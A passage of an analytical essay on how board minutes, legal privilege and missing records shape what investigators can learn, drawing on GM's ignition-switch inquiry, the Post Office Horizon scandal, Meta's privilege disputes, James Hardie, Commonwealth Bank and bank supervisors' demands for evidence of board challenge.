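This is a good objection to the claim about trends, at least for the early years. It is weaker for 2011. By then, according to Valukas, GM staff knew about a pattern of airbag failures and outside lawyers had warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages. Slavitt replies that outside lawyers nearly always predict disaster, so in-house lawyers learn to discount their warnings. He concedes, though, that junior lawyers were reluctant to raise concerns and that the department should have stepped in when safety meetings kept being delayed. He also thinks Valukas may have been too lenient with the senior lawyers.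 Senator Claire McCaskill made a similar complaint when she asked how GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, had kept his job. Millikin told the Senate that some of his lawyers "didn't do their jobs" (*Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*).

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought the whole company had got off lightly, and called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). It objected that Valukas had interviewed nobody about GM's choice in 2001 of the less safe of two switch designs, and that he had set aside some 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries in the recalled models that GM had filed with NHTSA.

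The group's best evidence is a decision that its director, Clarence Ditlow, pointed out in a letter to Valukas. On 26 May 2004, GM's Field Action Decision Committee ordered a safety recall of two other models because they could stall while moving. Valukas attributes the delay largely to GM's engineers not regarding a stall as a safety problem, but this senior committee had formally treated it as one in the same year the engineers began studying the Cobalt. He doesn't mention this recall in his report. The two cases were not identical, since the earlier fault could also stop the car from restarting, and GM acted only after a long argument with NHTSA. Some engineers may never have heard of the decision, but ignorance is a much less convincing explanation for the people who ran the recall process.

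Ditlow went further and concluded that Valukas had designed the report to avoid a criminal prosecution. The omissions don't prove that, and prosecutors did charge GM in September 2015. GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Jennings and Trautman argue more modestly that inquiries by company-hired lawyers concentrate on whether anyone meant to do wrong and give too little attention to how cost pressure distorts judgement of risk.

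### What the directors' records showed

GM's shareholders also sued the directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. In June 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, partly because the records of the board and its committees showed a good-faith effort to monitor risk. Even if GM's reporting system was poor, that would not be enough to support an oversight claim.

The dismissal is consistent with what Valukas found. He told the House committee that GM's senior leaders did not know about the switch for years, and even good board minutes can omit a risk that never reached the board. Representative Diana DeGette said at the same hearing that the leaders' ignorance was "nothing to be proud of", but it helped the directors in court. If the board papers had included careful notes from the engineers, the shareholders could have cited them as a warning.

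Barra told the committee that GM had since moved safety decisions to the highest levels of the company. Executives at that level are more likely to have someone taking minutes, but they still depend on an engineer further down being willing to state in writing that a stall is dangerous.

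## The Post Office, Meta and bank examiners: what legal privilege keeps out of view

Nobody could show that a lawyer had told General Motors engineers to stop taking notes. In 2013, a lawyer advising Britain's Post Office heard that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of meetings about software faults, and he objected in writing. His objection was legal advice, so privilege helped keep it from the public for more than seven years.

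### The Horizon calls

Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and it prosecuted hundreds of them, though in many cases the software was at fault.

Simon Clarke, a barrister, was senior in-house counsel at Cartwright King, a law firm that acted for the Post Office (*First Witness Statement of Simon Clarke*, 2024). On 3 July 2013 he advised the Post Office to collect every known Horizon fault, complaint and repair in one place. English prosecutors must give the defence material that might weaken the prosecution's case, and the Post Office's lawyers and expert witness could not disclose faults they had never heard of.

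The Post Office set up a weekly conference call, with minutes to be kept in a central file. After the third call, Clarke heard that things were going wrong and wrote an advice dated 2 August, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Disclosure* (2025) reproduces in full. According to the advice, someone had typed up the minutes of one call and emailed them round, and an instruction followed to destroy the emails and minutes. The word relayed to Clarke was "shredded". Minute-takers were to send their handwritten notes, untyped, to the head of security, and some people wanted no minutes at all. Clarke also reported that the Post Office had supposedly been advised: "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable."

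He called this wrong in law and in principle. A prosecutor's duty covers information as well as documents, so an investigator who knows of a fault has to record it and pass it on. He warned that deciding not to keep a record in order to avoid disclosure could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. But he confined this to criminal law. A company that doesn't prosecute anyone has no general duty to write down what its staff know, and the Companies Act's rule about minutes applies to directors' meetings, not to weekly calls among employees.

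Susan Crichton, the Post Office's general counsel, replied on 16 August, attributing Clarke's advice to "statements purportedly made" about the calls (*Letter to Andy Cash from Susan Crichton re Horizon Calls*, 2013). Rodric Williams, another Post Office lawyer, had sent her a draft with the same phrase that morning (*Email chain from Rodric Williams to Susan Crichton*, 2013). "Purportedly" left open whether anybody had said these things. Clarke had not named whoever gave the instruction, but *Post Office staff defended Horizon in 'an almost religious panic', inquiry told* (The Independent, 2024) reports an allegation that it was John Scott, then head of security. Clarke told the inquiry that it was a "deliberate back-covering exercise".

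Clarke's account of the shredding was second-hand, so it may be wrong about who said what. But he wrote it within days and had little to gain by accusing a client. A colleague's statement, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), supports the earlier part of his account. The colleague remembered a meeting at which Clarke advised the Post Office to hold a weekly call, and had taken notes but no longer had access to them.

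Clarke's advice came to light through appeals by convicted subpostmasters. The Court of Appeal quoted it in April 2021, when it quashed 39 convictions. Somebody then asked the Post Office for the minutes of board meetings that had dealt with the advice. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also published an email about this request, in which a writer who signed himself "Al" told fellow directors that 2013 seemed to be "the pivotal year when PO doubled down", a remark that few company secretaries would record in minutes.

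### The Sparrow redactions

A sub-committee of the board was in charge of Project Sparrow, the Post Office's codename for its dealings with campaigning subpostmasters, members of parliament and Second Sight, a firm of independent investigators looking into Horizon. The Post Office's *Project Sparrow Sub-Committee Minutes* (2014) for 9 April list the chair, two non-executive directors, the chief executive and the general counsel as "present", and other managers as "in attendance". The general counsel therefore seems to have been a member of the committee as well as its adviser.

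In 2021, the Post Office released heavily redacted minutes of two April 2014 meetings, after its former chief executive Paula Vennells had disclosed the project's existence. The BBC obtained the full text in January 2024. Its article *Post Office accused of cover-up over secret Horizon documents* reports that the redactions had hidden a plan to sack Second Sight. Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, told the BBC that they had always known of a cover-up but that it was "very difficult to find proof". Later that year, the Post Office released both sets of minutes in reply to a freedom of information request, withholding only one signature from each.

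The minutes recorded the plan, so this was not defensive minute-taking. Anyone with the unredacted text could have learned in 2014 that the board's sub-committee was considering getting rid of the people investigating Horizon. It is also hard to see how privilege could have justified hiding this. The sub-committee may well have taken legal advice, but a decision to dismiss an investigator is a business decision, even if a lawyer is present. The Post Office claimed privilege very freely. In a 2018 lawsuit it even tried to claim it for the name "Project Sparrow", according to Post Office Scandal, the website of a journalist who received the redacted minutes.

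### Four documents at Meta

The dispute at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, concerned records further from the boardroom. In October 2023 the District of Columbia sued Meta under the District's consumer protection law over harm to young users. Meta handed over four sets of messages between its researchers, then took them back, saying they repeated advice from its lawyers. The District asked a judge to order Meta to return them.

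The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, describes the four documents. In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government enforcers could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers saw. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit", and that Meta was already facing a large group of related lawsuits in California.

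Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District, the side seeking the documents must show probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and that someone misused the advice. The exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but she said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had done so.

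The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege through a 2021 interview in which its president of global affairs denied that the company buried research it disliked. The District said Meta could not deny this publicly while withholding messages that contradicted the denial. Williams rejected the argument because the interview had not revealed any legal advice. A company can therefore deny something publicly and still use privilege to withhold evidence that it happened, unless an exception applies.

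Meta called the discussions "routine, appropriate" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. Meta then asked the District's Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a lower court's clear error, and lost in July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, so the denial does not mean the court found that she was right.

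### The same documents in California

In January 2026, two judges in California considered the same four documents and let Meta keep its privilege over them. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, describes the federal decision. The researchers had discussed changing the wording of a study proposal but apparently had not done so. The federal judge found nothing about altering evidence in the third document, only talk of redesigning the study. The slides in the fourth had changed, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. The judge ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, and warned that his reasoning would fail if those versions did not exist.

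The law differs between the two places, and the judges also considered different evidence. The California judge considered sworn statements from Meta employees denying that they had destroyed anything, while Williams refused to look at such statements, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The California decision looks better supported on the narrow question of whether anyone destroyed evidence.

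Old versions of a document can be more useful to an investigator than the lawyers' messages, because they show exactly which sentences were removed. But there is no old version to compare if a lawyer talks a researcher out of a study before anyone writes a proposal. In the other California ruling, the Los Angeles judge held that advice on the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

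Legal advice may also limit what senior people see. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, a lawyer for the states asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about messages between staff who were preparing the slides for him. The messages referred to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure", Michigan Public (2026) reports. Mosseri said he had not known of the exchange. He testified that he couldn't think of a time when he had encouraged staff to bring him less information, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). If he was telling the truth, the advice may have kept him from knowing something he would have wanted to know. The same could happen to a board. Its minutes would accurately describe its discussion of the paper it was given, but no director would know what an earlier draft had said.

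The next day Meta settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia for at least $12 billion, as Gathright (2026) reports in *D.C. Could Receive Up to $130 Million From Meta*. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict on any of this.

### Advice, labels and missing records

Suppose that, in the AI launch imagined earlier, the general counsel had written to the board about the company's liability if criminals got past the new filter. That is legitimate advice on a risk and should stay privileged. An inspector can do without it, because privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts. The inspector can still ask about the test results, the doubt about the filter and the decision to launch.

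Suppose the head of safety sends the test results to the general counsel, copies in the chief executive and marks the email "privileged", and the three of them discuss whether to delay. They are discussing a business decision, even though one of them is a lawyer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the Oakland trial, said that she would not protect instructions from "a lawyer with a business hat on" and that lawyers' comments on ongoing research were business advice. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) also reports her view that a researcher could describe the original version of a report even if the lawyer's request to change it was privileged.

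Somebody has to challenge a privilege label, which is difficult for an inspector who may see only an entry in a list, or nothing. Judges can read a disputed document privately and decide. Companies are evidently tempted to claim privilege too often. A federal judge told Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again after the plaintiffs alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege (Law360, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

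Advice not to create a record is the hardest to police. If the general counsel suggests leaving the outside testers' request out of the minutes, or delaying the full-scale trial of the filter until after the launch, the advice may be lawful. Clarke could condemn similar advice because the Post Office, unlike most companies, was a prosecutor with a duty to record. The crime-fraud exception is a poor remedy because whoever invokes it needs some evidence of misconduct before seeing the messages. The District had that evidence only because Meta had already handed the messages over.

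Authors have tried to use the crime-fraud exception against AI developers in copyright suits over the use of pirated books as training data. One attempt against Meta failed in September 2025, partly because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) concluded that the document was written after the alleged crime was complete.

There is still a serious case for privilege. The Chamber's brief, which Valukas's firm Jenner & Block wrote, argues that companies face so many rules that they need constant advice on how to obey them, and won't ask for it frankly if an opponent may read the answer. Lawyers who review drafts also correct real mistakes, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion. The Chamber objects that Williams's idea of "obfuscating" liability could cover almost any advice about reducing legal risk. This objection is persuasive,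 because her order doesn't clearly distinguish obfuscation from ordinary caution.

Clarke's case is perhaps the best evidence for both sides of the argument over privilege. He could tell his client in private that it might be committing a crime, and he kept working for it afterwards. The BBC's *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer* reports that when the inquiry asked him why, he said barristers don't just walk away from their clients. That is how privilege is meant to work, but people whom the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted went without a document that might have helped them.

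### Showing privileged material to a supervisor

An American company that voluntarily shows privileged material to a government agency usually loses the privilege against everyone else. Banks have an exception under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress passed in 2006. Anyone who gives information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority as part of supervision keeps whatever privilege they had against others. Examiners can read a law firm's memo about a bank's weak controls against money laundering, and a shareholder who sues the bank can't demand the memo on the ground that the examiners have a copy.

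The section does not settle whether a bank has to hand the memo over. Federal banking agencies have long claimed that it does, because the laws on bank examinations give them access to a bank's records and make no exception for privileged ones. Banks' lawyers reply that general words about access cannot override such an old right unless Congress clearly says so. In early 2012 the section did not yet cover the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gave the Bureau a particular reason to press the point. It argued that because it could compel banks to produce privileged material, a bank that complied was not acting voluntarily and so waived nothing. It also promised to ask for such material only when it could not practicably get the information elsewhere. Congress added the Bureau to the section that December, but the change dealt only with waiver, not with whether the Bureau could compel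 banks to produce privileged material. No appeal court appears to have decided that question. In practice, a bank that refuses annoys an agency whose approval it will need for other things.

British supervisors have less power to obtain privileged documents. Section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prevents them from using their powers under the Act to demand privileged communications. In 2020 the Court of Appeal also refused to let the accounting regulator force the retailer Sports Direct to hand over privileged documents. Firms may still share them voluntarily, and English judges accept limited waiver, in which a firm shows a document to a regulator on agreed confidential terms and keeps its privilege against everyone else. That rule comes from case law and applies beyond banks, so an AI developer in London could probably use it.

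No American law appears to give AI developers the protection that banks have under 1828(x), which covers only disclosures to financial supervisors. Most federal appeals courts have refused to create a general exception that would preserve privilege for material shown to the government. The one that covers California, where several leading AI developers are based, refused in 2012 even though prosecutors had promised confidentiality. If a developer there voluntarily showed a government inspector its lawyers' memo on a launch, it might have to give the same memo to anyone who later sued over the model. Its lawyers would therefore probably tell it not to share the memo, even if the memo was reassuring.

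## James Hardie and Commonwealth Bank: minutes that disagree with directors' memories

Investigators who obtain a board's minutes may find that the directors dispute them. In Australia, directors of James Hardie, a building products company, denied approving an announcement, although the minutes recorded their approval. Years later, the chair of Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest banks, testified that she had challenged managers at a meeting, but its minutes record no challenge. The James Hardie dispute went through three courts in a little over five years. The public inquiry at which the bank's chair testified made no finding about the minutes.

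### A draft announcement and some early minutes

Two James Hardie subsidiaries had made asbestos products until 1987, and people who fell ill were claiming compensation from them. Nobody could say how many more claims would come, because some asbestos diseases appear many years after exposure. The parent company wanted to separate itself from the two subsidiaries by handing them to a new foundation, which would pay the claims. Managers were in a hurry because they expected that a new accounting standard would require the company to show the cost of future claims in its accounts.

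In January 2001 managers proposed giving the foundation the subsidiaries' existing assets and little else. The minutes record the chairman's view that the idea "appeared to have some merit" but that the funding needed more work. According to the High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012), the board had in fact rejected the proposal.

In February, managers came back with an extra A$112 million, payable over time and with a present value of A$72 million. They admitted in the board papers that they could not give outsiders "any certainty" that the money would meet all future claims. But a slide at the meeting described a surplus as the most likely outcome.

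The company's law firm, Allens, circulated the first draft of the minutes on 7 February, eight days before the meeting. It already recorded that the chairman had tabled an announcement to the stock exchange and that the board had approved it, though nobody had yet written an announcement for this version of the plan. One appeared on the evening of 14 February. The meeting began at nine the next morning, and at 7.24 Greg Baxter, the head of corporate affairs, emailed his revisions to the announcement's author with the comment "this is the version I will take to the Bd meeting". His version described the foundation as "fully-funded", with enough money for all legitimate claims.

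The board approved the separation. Managers kept editing the announcement that day and published it on 16 February. The foundation did not have enough money to cover the claims that were reasonably foreseeable at the time.

On 21 March the general counsel, Peter Shafron, sent a revised draft of the minutes to two executives. It left out some of the resolutions in the lawyers' draft and reordered others, but kept the entry about the announcement. The board approved the minutes in early April, and the chairman signed them as a correct record.

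### The directors' denial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued in February 2007. It alleged that the directors had failed in their duty of care by approving a draft they should have known was misleading. The directors replied that they had not approved any draft and that the entry in their minutes was false.

This was an awkward defence, because in Australia it is an offence to let a false statement into a company's minutes without taking reasonable steps to check it. The directors were asked why they had approved the minutes in April. One said he never read board minutes, and others said they had not read these carefully enough. Eight people who attended the February meeting gave evidence more than seven years later, and none specifically remembered anyone tabling the draft or the board approving it.

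Still, the directors could point to plenty of errors in the minutes. The minutes recorded the company's contribution as A$65 million, but the figure in the slides was A$72 million. The minutes also listed the wrong person among those authorised to sign documents, misdated a shareholder's notice and put some events in the wrong order. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the general counsel normally cleared important announcements before the board saw them, but none of them had seen this one before the meeting. The directors also asked why managers felt free to change the text afterwards if the board had approved it.

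The minutes also missed the one-month deadline in section 251A. Mondaq's *The importance of properly attending to minutes and contents* notes that the company secretary received them only on 7 April, so they lost their special status as evidence. One director, Geoffrey O'Brien, argued in submissions to the High Court of Australia that the minutes were the only document that proved the approval, and that ASIC's case had to fail if they were unreliable.

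The trial judge believed the minutes, but in December 2010 the Court of Appeal of New South Wales did not, largely because ASIC had never called David Robb, the Allens solicitor who supervised the drafting and attended the meeting. In May 2012 the High Court, Australia's highest court, restored the findings against seven non-executive directors and Shafron, and sent the question of penalties back to the Court of Appeal.

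### Why the flawed minutes prevailed

Six High Court judges, writing together, thought the Court of Appeal's basic mistake was to treat the minutes as one clue among many. Minutes that a board adopts soon after a meeting are direct evidence of what it decided, so ASIC did not need the court to infer anything. The directors, however, needed it to infer from the surrounding facts that the entry was false, and every one of those facts was also compatible with the entry being true.

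A wrong figure in one entry does not show that another entry is wrong, and drafting minutes early does not make them false, especially if somebody revises them after the meeting, as happened here. The announcement was changed later, but the judges did not think that board approval fixes every word of a document. The board also approved a deed at that meeting, and there was evidence that executives and lawyers were still amending it in the early hours of the next morning. The edits to the announcement left its misleading message intact. The judges also thought it very unlikely that Robb would have sworn that minutes he had supervised were untrue. His absence as a witness suggested at most that he couldn't remember the meeting.

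ASIC also had evidence from outside the boardroom. Copies of the 7.24 draft, the document at the centre of the case, were found in the files of Allens, with handwritten comments by its solicitors, and in those of a company linked to a large shareholder. O'Brien and another director were associated with that shareholder's group. James Hardie had no copy because it destroyed earlier drafts of its announcements, and the directors who testified did not keep their board papers.

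The directors' behaviour after the meeting did not support their recollections either. The company sent them the published announcement, which made the same claims as the draft, and there was no evidence that any of them complained. A secretary arranged a conference call on 20 February for directors who wanted to hear about the reaction to the announcement. The directors who testified did not remember the call, but the trial judge found that it took place and that at least one of them, Meredith Hellicar, took part. Justice Heydon, who wrote separately, thought the board's approval of the minutes in April was a "much better guide" than testimony seven years later.

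The result is probably right, but the entry was weaker evidence than the High Court's language suggests. Allens had written it eight days before the meeting, so it would have been in the draft whatever the board did. If it was wrong, it would have stayed in the final minutes unless somebody noticed and removed it, and by their own account the directors were not reading closely enough to notice. Baxter's email, the annotated copies, the lack of any protest and the company's legal duty to announce such an important decision immediately are stronger evidence of the approval. A court has good reason to stop directors from disowning minutes they have approved, but someone who only wants to know what happened at a meeting should give more weight to the evidence around the minutes.

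Even if the board did approve the draft, its approval is weak evidence of how the directors weighed the risk that the money would run out. James Hardie's board did not usually vote. The chairman summed up, and directors agreed or stayed silent. Two directors had joined by telephone without a copy of the draft and did not ask for one, and the trial judge found that they had breached their duty by assenting anyway. The short resolution did not distinguish these two from the directors who had the text in front of them.

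The best evidence that anyone questioned the funding comes from one director's memory. Michael Brown testified that he asked the chief executive, Peter Macdonald, whether the money would be sufficient. Macdonald answered that the plan would not work unless the company could tell people there was enough. Brown said that this was not an answer and asked again. Macdonald then assured him that there would be enough and that the company had "the best actuarial modelling". The trial judge accepted this account. It was more credible because it did little to help Brown's defence, as it showed the board seeking the same assurance that the announcement later gave the public.

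### The challenge missing from Commonwealth Bank's minutes

Kenneth Hayne, one of the six judges, later led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) into misconduct in Australia's financial industry. In November 2018 it questioned Catherine Livingstone, the chair of Commonwealth Bank. She had become chair in January 2017 but was already a director in October 2016. She testified that at a board meeting that month she had challenged managers about warnings from AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering laws.

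She said that the managers "could not articulate the problem, nor the root cause", and that she intended to act once she became chair, according to the Guardian's live coverage as preserved by News Sniffer. Money Management reports her saying that the episode persuaded her to take the job.

The minutes of the October meeting record that management presented its regulatory report and that "matters were discussed", according to *Final round of royal commission hearings*, an article by the Australian Institute of Company Directors. They include no challenge by Livingstone or anyone else. Rowena Orr, the barrister questioning her, asked whether she accepted that the minutes left out "a very significant exchange". According to Malay Mail (2018), Livingstone accepted this but pointed out that she was testifying under oath. Orr reminded her that failing to keep proper minutes is an offence and asked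 for an explanation. Livingstone said that minutes don't usually record discussions verbatim.

A secretary can record a challenge without quoting it word for word. One sentence saying that directors had asked what caused the money-laundering failures, and were not satisfied with the answer, would have been enough.

The headline of the fullest account of the exchange, *No evidence to back up Livingstone's claims* (Hastie, 2018), overstates the case against Livingstone, because her sworn testimony was itself evidence. Unlike the James Hardie directors, she did not have to show that her minutes were false, because "matters were discussed" could describe either a fierce argument or two polite questions.

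Andrew Mohl, a fellow director, then wrote in an email that he did not recall Livingstone challenging managers about the money-laundering reports at that meeting. Banking Day's *Tall Mohl tale plays at Livingstone* quotes the email and says that she stood by her testimony. It also cites an Australian Financial Review report that Peter Speed, a Sydney lawyer, would lead an external review. Mohl's email counts against her, but not heavily. He did not say that the challenge never happened, and a question that persuaded Livingstone to become chair may have seemed routine to him.

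Hayne's report made no finding about the minutes, as Murphy and Arora point out, so it left open whether the bank had met its legal duty. The AICD argued that Livingstone's challenge was not a "resolution", and quoted a judge's remark from 1991 that "speeches and arguments normally do not appear in minutes". But section 251A requires companies to record "proceedings" as well as resolutions. A director's challenge to a report on money laundering could reasonably count as part of the proceedings, though the 1991 remark makes it doubtful that a court would agree.

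### Guidance since the hearings

In 2019, the year after Livingstone testified, the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia published their joint statement on minutes along with Hogan-Doran and Gration's legal opinion. According to MinterEllison's *The AICD and the Governance Institute share their perspective on minute taking*, part of the statement dealt with how minutes should treat challenge and dissent.

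In October 2019 ASIC published a review of how the boards of seven large financial companies, including Commonwealth Bank, oversaw risks such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. It found that important information about these risks was often hard to find in long, dense board papers. This makes an entry like the bank's even less informative, because if the minutes record only that managers presented a report and that directors discussed matters, a reader can't tell which of the report's warnings the directors noticed.

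The institutes updated their statement in May 2025, mainly because companies had begun using AI tools to draft minutes. Their handout *Board minutes in the age of AI* (2025) says that the refreshed legal opinion found no change in the law on minutes, although practice had changed. Law firms have been cautious about the tools. MinterEllison's summary of the update, *AICD and Governance Institute*, says that boards can plainly use AI for minutes, and that the question is whether they should. Mallesons' *All above board* recommends banning the use of what it calls open-source AI platforms to read board papers or prepare minutes, because putting privileged documents into one may waive the company's privilege.

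A reliable recording of either meeting would have settled these disputes quickly. In 2018 the AICD said that minutes should not serve as a transcript, and the two institutes' 2025 update concerns tools for drafting minutes, not keeping a full record of what people said.

### Choosing between paper and memory

Minutes are much more likely to omit a challenge that happened than to record an approval that didn't. To record a false approval, somebody has to write a specific untrue statement and the directors have to let it through, while a challenge can go unrecorded just because the secretary wrote briefly. An outsider should therefore usually treat a recorded approval as stronger evidence that the board approved something than a missing challenge is that nobody objected. The difference is smaller when the minutes were drafted before the meeting, because the untrue statement may have been an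 honest prediction that nobody corrected.

How much an omission means depends on what the board normally records. Under the Australian rulings described earlier, a gap in detailed minutes supports a stronger inference than a gap in brief ones. Someone with access to Commonwealth Bank's other minutes from 2016 could therefore test Livingstone's explanation. The silence about money laundering would be suspicious if the secretary regularly noted directors' questions on other subjects, but it would mean very little if one item after another ended with "matters were discussed".

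Drafts can help with both kinds of error. At James Hardie, they showed that the entry about the announcement predated the announcement, and that someone had worked on the minutes after the meeting. In a case like Livingstone's, an investigator would want to know whether an early draft mentioned the challenge and, if so, who removed it. The secretary's handwritten notes would be even more useful, if the company had kept them despite the common advice to destroy them.

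What directors did after a meeting is often better evidence than what they remember of it. The James Hardie directors later said they would never have approved the announcement, but apparently none of them objected after receiving it. We might expect a director who gets a poor answer about money laundering to ask for a better report or email the chair. Livingstone might have done neither because, by her account, she was waiting to take over as chair. That is plausible but hard to test, because the changes she made in 2017 would look much the same if she had first understood the problem a few months after the meeting.

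Pay decisions can also show how a board weighed a risk, because a board that is worried about one can cut bonuses. Livingstone sat on the bank's remuneration committee, and Orr showed her a letter in which the bank's risk officer told the committee that no risk issues in the year to June 2016 justified changing the proposed bonuses. Hastie reports that Livingstone agreed the bank already knew about its money-laundering problems when the committee met, and that she conceded the outcome was inappropriate. This shows that a known risk had no effect on a decision it should have affected, though it doesn't show that she stayed silent in October.

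An outsider should also ask who benefits from a memory. The James Hardie directors stood to escape liability if the court accepted that they had never approved the draft. Livingstone's recollection made her look like a diligent director of a bank in trouble. They may not have been lying, since people sincerely remember events in ways that suit them. But both accounts needed more support from other evidence than Brown's did.

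Investigators in both cases arrived too late to get much from witnesses. Livingstone was recalling a meeting from two years earlier, and the James Hardie witnesses were recalling one from more than seven years earlier. An inspector based at a company could speak to several directors separately within a few days of a meeting, before they read the draft minutes and all came to remember the same version.

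## Bank supervisors who ask for evidence of challenge

Bank supervisors read many minutes as vague as Commonwealth Bank's "matters were discussed", and several supervisors have told boards to record directors' challenges. When a board's minutes then improve, its directors may be asking more questions, or its secretary may have learned what supervisors look for.

### What supervisors ask for

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2015 it reviewed how the boards of 113 of them worked. Its staff read board papers and minutes, met senior people at each bank and sat in on one or two board meetings. The ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) concluded that most of the boards needed better debate. Some met too rarely or too briefly, some received their papers late, and several were dominated by one person or group.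 Committee minutes often lacked detail. The ECB wanted boards to record what they reviewed, recommended and decided, along with any dissenting opinions.

In its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB accepted that directors sometimes challenge managers outside meetings, but expected substantial debate to take place in the boardroom and the minutes to show it. As an example of good practice, it described minutes that make clear the different views and the nature of the non-executive directors' challenge.

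The draft drew more than 1,000 comments, and the ECB has dropped it. In June 2026 Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, announced that a report on good practices would replace it, probably in early 2027. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026) explains that a bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of those practices, and that departing from a guide should not by itself provoke a reaction from supervisors. Banks had been pushing for this kind of restraint. The Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL), in *Governance matters because trust matters*, objected to "an ever-growing accumulation of formal requirements and documentation" when it responded to another set of European governance guidelines. But the EU's securities regulator still wants minutes to capture challenge, escalation and follow-up, according to Mondaq's *ESMA’s final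 report on management bodies*.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of Britain's two financial supervisors, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Barnett Waddingham's *CP18/15 corporate governance board responsibilities* summarises a 2015 draft in which the PRA said it would expect to see evidence of effective challenge, especially on key strategic decisions. The PRA leaves boards some freedom over how to provide this evidence. The law firm RPC is more cautious, and says in *PRA refreshes Corporate Governance approach in Supervisory Statement* that it often recommends that firms record even ad hoc discussions, so that they can prove the challenge took place.

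The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, has been much more direct. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, boards must review and approve a yearly report on whether retail customers are getting good outcomes. The FCA read the first reports from 180 firms and asked for minutes where they existed. *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024) praises a board on which one member did not believe that current plans would fix problems affecting vulnerable customers. The firm's records showed the objection and that a senior manager had to deal with it. Another firm supplied a list of everything its board had asked for during the year, with progress on each request. But Financial Institutions News reported that the FCA could not always find evidence of effective challenge in the minutes.

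The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors’ Effectiveness*, a 2021 letter known as SR 21-3, applies to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed expects their boards to allow time for candid debate, and directors to challenge managers when information is incomplete or a weakness appears, but the letter does not mention minutes. It was part of a wider effort to clarify what the Fed expected of boards. According to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021), the Fed examined 27 older letters on the subject, revised 12 and made nine inactive.

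US regulators have since moved further away from judging banks on their paperwork. In October 2025 two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to reserve most formal criticisms for breaches of law and for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. The following month the Fed published instructions for its examiners not to let processes and documentation distract them from material financial risks. American examiners therefore have less reason to formally criticize a bank for thin minutes. Such criticisms are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how far their number has fallen.

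The new American approach should reduce the demand for empty phrases. It also has a drawback if Elderson is right that bad governance is often the earliest sign that a bank is heading for trouble. A board that never questions its managers can seem harmless for years before the bank suffers losses.

### How a request for evidence becomes box-ticking

Suppose a supervisor samples a bank's minutes and finds almost no challenge. It can't tell from the minutes alone whether the directors kept quiet or the secretary wrote briefly, so it criticises the bank for lack of evidence and sets a deadline. Changing how directors behave could take a year and might require new directors, but the secretary can add a sentence about robust discussion to each important item in an afternoon. If the supervisor wants specific questions, the chair can ask two directors to prepare some, and managers can prepare the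 answers. The next sample looks better, the supervisor closes its finding, and other banks hear from their advisers what worked.

When a supervisor asks for evidence of challenge, minutes that describe challenge can become weaker evidence that it happens. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks have boards that really challenge managers. Before the supervisor asks, minutes describe challenge at 20 of those banks and 5 of the others, so a bank with such minutes has an 80% chance of having a board that really challenges managers. After the supervisor asks, the numbers rise to 48 and 42. No board has changed, but the increase from 25 banks to 90 looks like a great success. The chance that such minutes come from a board that really challenges managers has fallen to 53%, barely above the 50% for a bank picked at random.

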